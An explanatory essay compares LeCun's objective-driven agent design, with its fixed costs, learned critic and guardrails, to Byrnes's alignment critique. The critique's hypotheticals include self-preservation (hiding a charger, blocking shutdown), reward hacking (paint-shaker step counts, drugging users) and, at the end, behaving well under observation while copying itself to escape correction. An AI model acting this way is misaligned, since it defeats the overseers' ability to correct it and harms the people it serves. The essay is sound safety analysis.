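# Fixed Costs and Learned Critics: Where a Wrong Goal Can Enter an Objective-Driven AI Agent

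## The parts of an objective-driven agent and the two ways its goal can go wrong

An objective-driven agent is an AI agent that chooses its actions by using a model of the world to search for those with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is a single number that rises with things the agent should avoid, such as damage, danger and wasted power, and with unfinished work. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, set out the design in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his 2026 Brown University lecture, *World Models*, he still presented the complete architecture as a long-term vision, though some working robot planners use parts of it.

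The cost has two parts. The designer writes one, and training never changes it. The agent learns the other from experience to predict the future value of the first. LeCun holds that the fixed part can make such agents safe. That depends on how the agent's learned parts affect its goal. These include both this predictor and the description of the world from which the agent computes every cost.

### The six modules

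Each module is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A trained module has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little to reduce an error measured on examples. A fixed module follows a formula its designer wrote. LeCun wants every module, trained or fixed, to be differentiable, which means one can calculate how a slight change in its input would change its output. A planner can then trace a high cost back through the modules to the action that caused it, and adjust that action.

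An example is a household robot that has to clear the dinner table. LeCun often mentions this job because a ten-year-old can do it without training, while robots, in his view, are far from being able to. The robot's designer has also given it a guardrail against hurting people.

The robot's perception module takes in signals from cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Its encoder, a trained network, turns them into a learned representation, or latent state, which is a list of numbers that describes the present scene. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number. In LeCun's proposal, the encoder trains together with the world model, largely on video. Training pushes the representation to hold as much information about the scene as possible while making the next representation easy to predict from the present one. The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the ripples on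 a pond.

The world model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as the part of the table behind a vase. The cost module gives each present or predicted state a number that LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors, and a short-term memory holds states together with their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task. If the task is to clear the table, it might tune perception to dishes and give the cost module a subgoal such as "this plate is in the sink".

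### One planning episode

LeCun describes two ways of acting. In the slower one, Mode-2, the robot plans, and each planning episode has seven steps.

1. Encode. The perception module turns the current sensor signals into a latent state, s₀, and the cost module computes the cost of that state.
2. Propose. The actor suggests a sequence of actions: grip the plate, lift it, roll to the sink.
3. Predict. The world model computes the state that would follow the first action, then the state that would follow the second, and so on, which gives s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.
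4. Sum the costs. The cost module assigns each predicted state its cost C, and the cost of the plan is the total: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ).
5. Improve the plan. The actor changes the sequence so that F falls, and steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times. The actor can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the actions move the cost fastest. Where the cost jumps abruptly, or the actions are a short list of options, it can use a method such as tree search instead.
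6. Act. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts again from a fresh look at the room.
7. Store. The memory keeps the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic, the learned part of the cost.

Control engineers have used this loop for decades under the name model-predictive control.

Planning is slow, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has a single world model. For practised tasks, LeCun adds a faster way of acting, Mode-1, in which a trained policy module maps the latent state directly to an action. Training reduces the difference between the policy's output and the action that planning found best in the same state. The trained policy can then give the planner a good first proposal, or it can choose the action alone, without using the world model or the cost.

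### What the cost contains

The cost of a state is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a trainable cost, the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each of the two is in turn a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms for a robot include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and a low battery, as well as curiosity, standing upright and a dislike of human pain. The terms take as input a latent state from either the encoder or the world model. LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change these terms, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The configurator, however, sets the weights u and v and may change them from one task to the next.

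An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. A child stands between the table and the sink. The robot's cost has three terms: contact with a person, with weight 10; power use, with weight 1; and the critic's forecast, with weight 1. The forecast is added at every predicted state, not only the last. On the straight route, the robot uses 1 unit of power in each of three predicted states, and the critic's forecasts are 2, 1 and 0. In the second state the robot's arm brushes the child, which the contact term scores at 0.5. The state costs are 3, 7 and 1, so F = 11. The route around the table uses 2 units of power per state and involves no contact, and the critic's forecasts are 1, 0 and 0. The state costs are 3, 2 and 2, so F = 7, and the robot takes this route because its total is lower.

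Why have a critic at all? A plan may reach ten seconds ahead while the harm comes an hour later, and running the world model that far takes too much computation. The critic learns to estimate, from a state, the intrinsic cost that will follow. For this the memory stores triplets: a time, the state at that time, and its intrinsic cost. In training, the critic retrieves a state sₜ together with the intrinsic cost at some later time t + h, and its parameters change so as to reduce the squared prediction error:

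(IC(sₜ₊ₕ) − TC(sₜ))²

Suppose the robot left a pan near the edge of the table, the critic predicted a cost of 1, and the intrinsic cost a minute later was 5. The squared error is 16, and training moves the prediction for similar states towards 5. LeCun calls this the simple scenario. More elaborate versions would predict a range of outcomes or a discounted total, in which later costs count for less. The stored states may be perceived by the robot or simulated by its world model, so some of the critic's training examples can come from events that never happened.

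LeCun also uses the critic as a learned cost for subgoals. He mentions that the agent can also obtain a critic term by watching an expert and inferring which cost the expert's behaviour seems to minimize.

LeCun's descriptions of the cost seem to conflict. In the 2022 paper, he writes that his agent differs from classical control because it learns both the world model and the cost function. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) contrast the design with reinforcement learning because the design's cost function is known. These remarks are compatible only if the first refers to the critic and the second to the intrinsic cost.

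### Task costs and guardrail costs

*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a Meta AI post from the February before the paper, already placed "hard-coded behavioral constraints" in the intrinsic cost and also mentioned task-specific costs. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), a lecture at MIT, LeCun later divided the objectives into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". For a trip from New York to Paris, the task cost is the distance to Paris. The guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory, so each dangerous state along the way adds to a plan's cost even if the plan ends well. *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, repeats the division and keeps the intrinsic cost and the critic in its diagram of the modules.

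For the household robot, "the table is clear" is a task cost and "do not hurt people" is a guardrail cost. Of the two, LeCun calls only the guardrail cost immutable, though he also uses that word for the intrinsic cost as a whole. The task cost changes with each job, and he leaves open how much of it a designer would write. In the 2022 paper, critic terms can represent subgoals, and the MIT lecture lists learning cost modules as a problem to solve.

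### Cost and reward

Much of the evidence about agents of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is the negative of intrinsic cost, so a state with an intrinsic cost of 5 has a reward of −5, and maximizing reward is the same as minimizing intrinsic cost. In LeCun's scheme, pleasure is likewise low or negative energy. Reinforcement learning also has critics, often called value functions. They predict future reward, so a high value corresponds to a low predicted cost.

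LeCun wants little reinforcement learning in his agent. In the lectures from 2023 to 2026, he reserves it for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

### Misspecification and goal misgeneralization

Misspecification means that the objective as written differs from what the designer wants, even though the agent computes it correctly. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), this often comes from under-specification, in which the designer leaves something out.

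Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the formula is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in situations unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and makes it stricter by requiring three things in the new situation: the system has the abilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a system as having an ability if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. A goal is whatever task the system's behaviour performs well, so the system need not contain anything like a desire.

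One experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a failure of ability. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It earned a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering competently round obstacles and accumulating negative reward, although it could observe that reward. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first result as goal misgeneralization and the second as a failure of ability. The first also produced the lower score, since an agent that did nothing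 or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. A more accurate world model would probably make the agent fail less often for lack of ability. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

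Both faults can produce the same accident. For example, the household robot mops the hall after dinner, and an hour later a resident slips on the wet stone floor and breaks her hip.

One version of the story is an example of misspecification. The designer wrote the guardrail "do not hurt people" as a limit on the force between the robot's body and a person. The robot never touched her, so the guardrail cost stayed at zero.

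In the other version, the guardrail covers every injury that follows from the robot's actions, so the fall registers as a very high cost. But the fall comes an hour later, long after the robot's plan ends, so only the critic could have predicted that cost. In the homes where the critic trained, floors dried quickly, and the only people who fell were already in the room. It learned to predict a high cost for a wet floor with someone on it and almost none for a wet floor in an empty room. The stone in the new home dries slowly, which is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. The robot waits until the hall is empty, mops it thoroughly and leaves. This is goal misgeneralization, because the robot's behaviour fits the goal "nobody is in the room while I mop", which had always agreed with "nobody gets hurt" during training.

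The two versions differ in what the fixed formula records after the fall, which is nothing in the first and a high cost in the second. The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. A guardrail might ignore falls while the critic misjudges the collisions that the guardrail does count.

### Six places where a wrong goal could enter

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for a single trained system with a single score. LeCun's agent has several trained modules, each with a training signal of its own, and a designer's formula besides. In the household robot a wrong goal could enter at six places:

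1. The content of the fixed cost. The designer's formula for "hurt" may omit some harms, as the limit on force did.
2. The encoder. The guardrail takes the latent state as its input, and the numbers in that state may fail to mark a person under a blanket as a person.
3. The world model. It may predict that a pan will stay on the table's edge when in fact it will fall, and the guardrail then scores a future that does not come about.
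4. The critic. Its forecast may rest on a cue that went along with harm only in training, such as the presence of someone in the room.
5. The configurator. It sets the weights and the subgoals, and could give "do not hurt people" too little weight for the job at hand. LeCun calls this module "the most mysterious" part of his proposal, and he leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.
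6. The policy. It may repeat an action that it learned from plans made in other homes, where planning afresh would have led to a different one.

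## The case that fixed costs make the agent safe by design

In a July 2025 conference interview, which appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun called the design "safe by construction" because of how the agent chooses actions. It can act only by searching for a plan that accomplishes the objective people have given it, and the guardrails limit which plans it may use. He said that such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

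LeCun thinks a machine with a goal can be harmful. In an older interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*, he said that a powerful machine without constraints such as "don't kill people" will do "damaging things to achieve this objective". He thinks laws serve a similar purpose for people because they change the cost of doing harm.

In his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun asked for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of good behaviour. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he objects that such examples cover the common questions people ask a language model but leave out many rarer ones. A guardrail formula applies to every state the planner considers, however rare, but its result is only as good as the encoder's description of that state.

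### Guardrails as limits on the search

LeCun describes guardrails in two ways. In the Harvard lecture they are terms that the planner minimizes along with the task cost. In the 2025 interview and in his April 2026 lecture at Brown, the planner accomplishes its task "subject to" them, which is how mathematicians introduce a constraint. Write T(sₙ) for the task cost of the last predicted state, G(sₜ) for the guardrail cost at step t, and w for the guardrail's weight. The planner then solves one of two problems:

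- Guardrail as a cost: minimize T(sₙ) + w(G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ)).
- Guardrail as a constraint: minimize T(sₙ) using only plans in which G(sₜ) = 0 at every step.

The robot with the child in its way shows the difference. The straight route, on which its arm brushed the child, had a total cost of 11, and the route around the table had a total of 7. If a thick carpet raises power use on the longer route from 2 units per state to 4, that route's total becomes 13, and a robot that adds up costs takes the straight route and brushes the child. If contact is a constraint, the robot rejects the straight route however much power the detour uses. LeCun's claim that his agents "will have to abide by those guardrails" is therefore strongest if the guardrails are constraints. The planner would also need a safe default, such as stopping, for when every available plan violates a constraint.

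LeCun also puts guardrails at each level of a plan. On the trip from New York to Paris, a high-level planner works with coarse states such as "at the airport". Each state becomes a subtask for a lower-level planner, which works out steps such as leaving the building and finding a taxi. A household robot might have a high-level guardrail against unpacking knives while children are in the kitchen and a low-level one against swinging its arm into someone.

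The levels are useful for different harms because, as LeCun explained at Brown, low-level predictions keep detail but become unreliable over long periods, while high-level predictions extend further ahead but lose detail. A high-level guardrail could therefore catch a harm that comes late, provided the coarse description still includes its cause. The description "hall mopped", for example, omits the fact that the stone is still wet.

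LeCun also allows for uncertainty: his world model can predict several possible futures, and the agent can plan for the average or the worst of them. Suppose a child steps into the robot's path in one of ten equally likely futures, with a contact cost of 20, and a detour would use 3 more units of power. The average contact cost is 2, less than the detour's 3, so a robot that plans for the average goes straight on. A robot that plans for the worst case compares 20 with 3 and takes the detour. It is safer, but it would be slow in a busy house, and it can guard only against futures that its world model predicts.

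### Why the intrinsic cost must not change

According to LeCun, the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", and he keeps it fixed to prevent drift. Suppose the contact term is w × c(s), where c(s) measures contact with a person, and training could adjust w to lower the plan's total cost F. Raising w by 1 would raise F by c(s₁) + … + c(sₙ), which is never negative. Training would therefore keep lowering w until contact with a child added nothing to F, and the robot could then have a low cost while behaving badly. If w is fixed, the agent can lower the contact term only by finding a plan with less predicted contact.

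The fixed formula protects against drift only if the encoder learns from prediction, as LeCun mostly proposes, and not from the cost. But in the 2022 paper, LeCun also lets the gradient of the cost pass back into the perception module, for learning as well as for planning. If the encoder learned this way, training could reduce the cost by changing how the agent represents the child.

### Why the critic's errors should be correctable

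The critic only forecasts the intrinsic cost and does not define what counts as harm, so experience can correct it. This is LeCun's best answer to the worry that a learned module reintroduces wrong goals. After the resident fell on the wet stone, training would raise the critic's forecast for similar floors, and next time the robot might dry the stone before leaving.

LeCun and Manyika discuss the same kind of correction in game-playing programs. The program plays a full game, and the result shows whether its value function overestimated or underestimated the moves along the way.

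Games are an easier case, however, because a program can lose any number of practice games without hurting anyone. The robot learns about wet stone only from a real fall or from one that its world model simulates, and its memory must also pair the fall with the mopping an hour earlier. The critic's overestimates of cost may last longer than its underestimates, because the agent avoids the states it expects to be costly and so never observes their true cost. The critic's mistakes are prediction errors, as LeCun holds, but experience may correct them only after somebody has been hurt.

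In LeCun's example, a self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to learn that driving too fast in a turn ends badly, while a person can foresee the skid. He prefers planning partly to avoid such lessons, and for the same reason he keeps reinforcement learning for when a plan fails. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his warning that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

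A failed plan can also help show which module needs adjusting. If the robot predicted a dry floor and found a wet one, its world model was wrong. If it correctly predicted a wet floor but expected no harm from it, the critic was wrong. Neither correction changes the intrinsic cost.

### Hardwired instincts

LeCun compares the fixed costs to animal instincts, most explicitly in an August 2025 LinkedIn reply to Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had argued that people cannot keep machines more intelligent than themselves permanently subservient, and that researchers should give such machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun called this "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to the news site Crest Africa. He named two main guardrails, "submission to humans" and "empathy".

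He also wanted many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes two of them, "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Hardwired objectives like these would be the machine's equivalent of the drives that evolution gave animals and humans.

LeCun's claim to have proposed the same thing earlier is only partly right. He and Hinton both want care for people to be built into AI, but Hinton rejects lasting subservience as a strategy, while LeCun lists submission first among his guardrails. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be better than their employer at solving problems. He says people "will still be their boss" and will decide what the systems work on.

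The simple rules are much closer than empathy to something an engineer could write down. Once the agent can locate people, a designer can express "do not swing your arm near people" in terms of distances and speeds. Empathy requires a measure of how somebody feels. LeCun suggested in 2022 that the energy could fall when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans, but he gave no formula, and critics object that nobody yet knows how to write one.

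His example from biology partly supports him. He suggests that parental instincts may explain why people and many other species also look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. If he is right, an inborn drive can produce care for weaker beings on a large scale. But by his own account, this care is a side effect of a drive that evolved to protect offspring, and a designer who hardwired something similar would have to predict where else it would apply.

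LeCun has also given two accounts of where curiosity comes from. In 2022, he included it among the drives that a designer could hardwire. In the conversation with Manyika, he explains a form of it through learning. A system estimates how reliable its predictions are, tries an action whose outcome it cannot predict well, and corrects its world model. He compares this to eight-month-old infants who throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall. The two accounts are compatible, since a fixed term could reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. But the agent would learn its uncertainty estimate, and the guardrails would have to stop it from running dangerous experiments.

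### Refining guardrails like aircraft

In the July 2025 interview, LeCun said that "how do we design or train those objectives and those guardrails" is "not a solved problem", but also not an infeasible one. The word "train" suggests that designers might not write every guardrail by hand. They could train one in advance and keep it fixed while the agent operates, but it would still be learned from examples and could contain the same kinds of error as a critic.

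LeCun's reply to people who doubt that the problem has a solution is that engineers will solve it gradually. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes him comparing present worries about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He says the work will not be easy and expects "a process of iterative refinement", in which mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but will not wipe out humanity. In the July 2025 interview, he estimated that an AI system is about as likely to endanger at least some people as someone's next jetliner is to blow up. He also expects systems at the level of a rat or a cat to come before human-level ones, which would give engineers time to learn.

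Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, who conducted the interview, pointed out that governments regulate aircraft far more closely than AI. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already needs careful testing and official authorization. Those requirements cover some uses, but the jetliner comparison is still a forecast. Aircraft became reliable through decades of work on designs that people could test and watch fail, whereas nobody has yet run LeCun's full agent. The comparison also assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, which people who fear an agent capable of taking control dispute.

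Gradual refinement is hard to reconcile with a cost that nobody may modify, unless engineers fix the guardrails for each version of the agent and revise them between versions, much as aircraft makers revise a design after an accident. The agent could then never weaken its own guardrails, but an unnoticed gap would remain until the next version.

LeCun takes the same engineering view in his most recent statement, reported in Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He called recent incidents with AI agents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". These agents were not the kind he proposes, so the incidents do not test his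 design. But his diagnosis implies that an agent that does what people ask is still unsafe if engineers build its limits badly.

### What exists so far

Only the search part of LeCun's case rests on working systems. These include classical model-predictive control and the robot planners with learned world models that he presented at Brown. In LeCun's diagram, one of these planners, DINO-WM, has a single cost, which is the distance between the predicted state and a target state. DINO-WM shows that an agent can plan towards a goal in a learned representation, but it does not test guardrails or an intrinsic cost with a critic.

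Those parts still exist only as a design. When LeCun first presented the architecture in 2022, Meta AI listed how to train the critic and how to build and train the configurator among the open questions. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared his paper to the basic principles of rocketry and said, "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets".

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes a company statement that it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that the company plans to do research first, then gradually bring in commercial partners.

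## The case that the fixed cost is unwritten and the critic adds a second error

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with LeCun that an agent with a world model, a critic and a planner is a plausible path to powerful AI, and he works full-time on how to give such an agent good motives. In May 2023 he replied to LeCun's paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun expects the intrinsic cost to make his agents controllable and kind, but his paper only lists what that cost might contain. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what code to write for it, and that the critic can go wrong even if the code is right.

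### Costs that give reasons to seek control

LeCun's candidates for the intrinsic cost include counterparts of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes objects that each gives a capable agent a reason to stop depending on people, because they might not recharge it, might damage it or might give it nothing new to do. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, holds resources and keeps its goal unchanged. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that an agent can't achieve its goal once it has been shut down.

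Suppose an empty battery has a cost of 50 for the household robot, and its world model predicts a 20% chance that the resident will forget to charge it tonight, so the expected cost is 10. Hiding a spare charger in the cellar uses 1 unit of power, so the robot hides one. It would still do so if the guardrail against hurting people had a hundred times more weight, because hiding a charger involves no contact with anyone. A hidden charger is fairly harmless, but an agent that could predict and influence people well would have many more such options.

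Byrnes doubts that two easy fixes would work. The first is to delete the three terms, but the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful task such as designing a better solar cell gives it the same reasons to seek control. The second is to treat the agent well, as a good employer treats staff, but people return kindness partly because they have innate drives towards friendship and following norms. Sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, yet they may cooperate only while it benefits them.

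LeCun does want social drives in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes replies that an agent with both kinds of drive would be "torn", and that nothing in the paper shows which kind would control its behaviour. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a response named after the world-model design in LeCun's paper, Roman Leventov argues that being torn could be useful, since a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He may be right, but that is no reason to expect the kinder drives to prevail. Making the social terms into constraints would give them priority, but the designer would still have to write them.

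### A guess at an empathy cost

Since LeCun gave no formula for empathy, Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would write one, and he says LeCun may have had something else in mind. His version has five steps:

1. The robot records video while it moves around, perhaps at random.
2. Paid workers rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans feeling joy, is it in human company, is a human praising it, and is a human in pain?
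3. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, which the first four answers raise and the last one lowers.
4. They train a neural network to predict the score from any video frame.
5. They freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score means a low cost.

Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, until in their delirium they thank it for keeping the drip on. This scene could score 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. If all five answers have equal weight and pain is subtracted, the total is 40. An ordinary dinner might score 8, 6, 10 and 2 on the first four, and 1 for pain because of a burnt finger, for a total of 25.

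He thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though he does not say that the agent would necessarily buy straps. He does not seek heroin himself, although his brain would presumably find it rewarding, and an agent's critic might likewise steer it away from the straps. The failure is misspecification, because a network that answered all five questions perfectly would still rate the drip above the dinner.

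Another of his examples depends on an error in the network's scoring. The agent finds that films of happy people also lower its cost, so it starts making films. While adjusting the image settings, it discovers a texture that sharply raises the network's score, and it plays the film in a loop, although nobody in the room is any happier. This seems harmless as long as nobody wants to switch the film off.

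A reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network's mistakes less severe, but he expected labelling to become harder because a latent state may contain the agent's own way of looking at a scene. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label could depend on which the agent is attending to, and labellers cannot easily read that from the numbers in a latent state.

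Another reader proposed a better target: how people today would judge an outcome if they understood it and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes accepted that the sketch in LeCun's paper leaves plenty of room for such improvements. But an agent could fully understand this idea even if its cost did not measure it. He asks for a strong reason to believe that the finished agent would not want to kill people, and he says his own proposals show only that a good outcome "seems at least possible".

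He does not think the missing formula has to be enormous. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, perhaps a few thousand, and that only a fraction of them matter for AI. He thinks a solution probably exists, since most people are sometimes kind. He calls this argument decent but not conclusive, because making a kind person may also require a human body and a childhood among humans.

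### The two generalization problems

Byrnes identifies two places where the agent must generalize beyond its training. The frozen classifier has to score scenes that the workers never labelled, and the critic has to forecast the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. In the reply to LeCun, he calls the classifier's problem an aspect of outer alignment, which asks whether the intrinsic cost tracks what the designer wants. The critic's problem belongs to inner alignment, which asks whether a plan's appeal to the agent tracks the intrinsic cost that would follow.

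These two errors roughly match misspecification and goal misgeneralization. The classifier complicates the match because it is part of the fixed cost but was trained on examples. Freezing it preserves every mistake it had when it was installed.

Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because of the way the planner searches. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that somebody has searched for because it makes a network fail. In LeCun's agent, the planner does the searching. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the critic correctly forecasts a cost of 10. For the other, a strange plan, it forecasts 2 when the true cost is 40. The critic's average error is only 0.038, but the planner chooses the strange plan every time because it has the lowest forecast cost. A planner with more options has more chances to find such a plan, and Byrnes is thinking of agents that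 can invent new technology. Experiments are needed to find out how often real planners exploit their critics in this way.

An obvious remedy is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the simplest versions to prevent the agent from learning new things or doing research. Engineers could also inspect the trained critic directly to see which plans it rates highly. If they could do that well enough, they might not need a perfect intrinsic cost.

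Leventov proposes an additional module, the Altruism Controller, that would keep statistics on how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from power, resources or curiosity. Saving energy should dominate when the robot plans an arm movement, but a plan for the whole day should mostly serve people. If battery charge suddenly dominated the day's plan, the controller would make the agent plan again or invoke the configurator. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it. The controller would also miss Byrnes's heroin example, where the plan's appeal comes almost entirely from the social terms.

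Leventov also suggests critic terms that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology and scientific reasoning. He acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines and that a network might not be able to learn them by imitation. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if one person's opinion settled every disagreement. Leventov doubts that designing the individual agent better is enough. He argues that cults and social media hijack people's social drives too, so society would have to give AI systems the right incentives from outside.

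### The theory of the brain behind the argument

Byrnes bases much of this on a theory of the brain, which he sets out in a series of posts on how to make brain-like AI safe. *Two Subsystems*, the third post, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and supplies innate signals such as pain. It corresponds to LeCun's intrinsic cost, although LeCun compares that cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem.

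In this theory, the Learning Subsystem proposes a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or a perception. Learned circuits called Thought Assessors predict what the thought would lead to, in terms the Steering Subsystem can use, such as a sweet taste or pain in the arm. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions into an overall judgement, which determines whether the brain keeps the thought or replaces it. The innate signals that actually follow then train the assessors. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022) likens the scheme to reinforcement learning with a world model and a critic that has several outputs. LeCun's critic, a weighted sum of terms, has much the same form.

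One of Byrnes's examples is a plan to order prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Eating the cake links its sweet taste to the idea of it, and afterwards the idea alone makes ordering attractive. *Social agency* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that ordering food when hungry may be a socially learned association rather than a plan made with a world model. If so, human behaviour supports the theory less strongly. The objection does not apply to LeCun's agent, which does plan with a world model.

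Value can spread from a rewarded event to whatever came before it through a method called temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent compares its estimate for the present situation with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next situation:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

V is the estimated future reward, which is a critic's cost forecast with the sign reversed, and α sets the size of the correction. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Suppose the household robot earns a reward of 10 when clean plates come out of the dishwasher. It first clears the table, then loads the machine. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

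| After run | V(table is bare) | V(dishwasher is loaded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

In the first run, only the loaded dishwasher gains value, because the reward follows it directly. In the second, the bare table gains 2.5, half the loaded dishwasher's value at that point. With more runs, both estimates approach 10. The robot has learned to value a bare table, although the fixed formula contains nothing about tables.

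Credit can therefore go to the wrong concept. In Byrnes's account, whatever thought is active when the reward comes gets the credit, so somebody who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit hard work or a pair of lucky underpants. Suppose the robot moves to a home where the rubbish bin stands beside the table. Throwing the plates away also leaves the table bare and uses less power than carrying them to the kitchen. If the robot plans only as far as the bare table, the critic gives both routes a value of 10, and the robot chooses the bin. No reward follows, and the critic's estimate for a bare table falls from 10 to 5. This correction comes after the plates are in the bin, and it also lowers the estimate for the kitchen route until the critic learns to tell the two situations apart.

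Byrnes thinks people show the same gap between fixed signal and learned value. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he gives the example of someone whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though it would produce a strong innate reward. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, and Byrnes describes this as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. This is good for the person, but a designer who wanted an agent to follow its reward function would see the same behavior in the agent as a loss of control.

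Byrnes says agents with a critic generally use it, not the reward function, to judge complex plans. LeCun's planner also applies the intrinsic cost to every predicted state, so Byrnes's objection is strongest for harms that occur after the plan ends.

### When corrections come too late

The same 2025 post is a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They had proposed agents that learn mostly from experience, with rewards built from measurements of the world. If a user asked for help with fitness, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and the user's feedback would adjust that network over time.

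Byrnes lists ways the agent could score well without doing what the user wants. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. He argues that adjusting the mixture of rewards does not help if every mixture rewards something dangerous, and calls the set of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". The objection applies equally to LeCun's configurator, which can change the weights of the cost terms but cannot supply a term that nobody has written.

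Silver had suggested that an agent could notice people's distress and adapt before it did much harm. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could force people to hide them. Another of his posts, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), attributes part of the difficulty to engineers writing reward functions in code rather than natural language. They have to turn the instruction "support human well-being" into something a program can compute.

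Engineers already deal with such faults by training an agent, watching it, switching it off when it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle. The agent might then behave well under observation while copying itself elsewhere, and the critic would be updated only after the copy had escaped.

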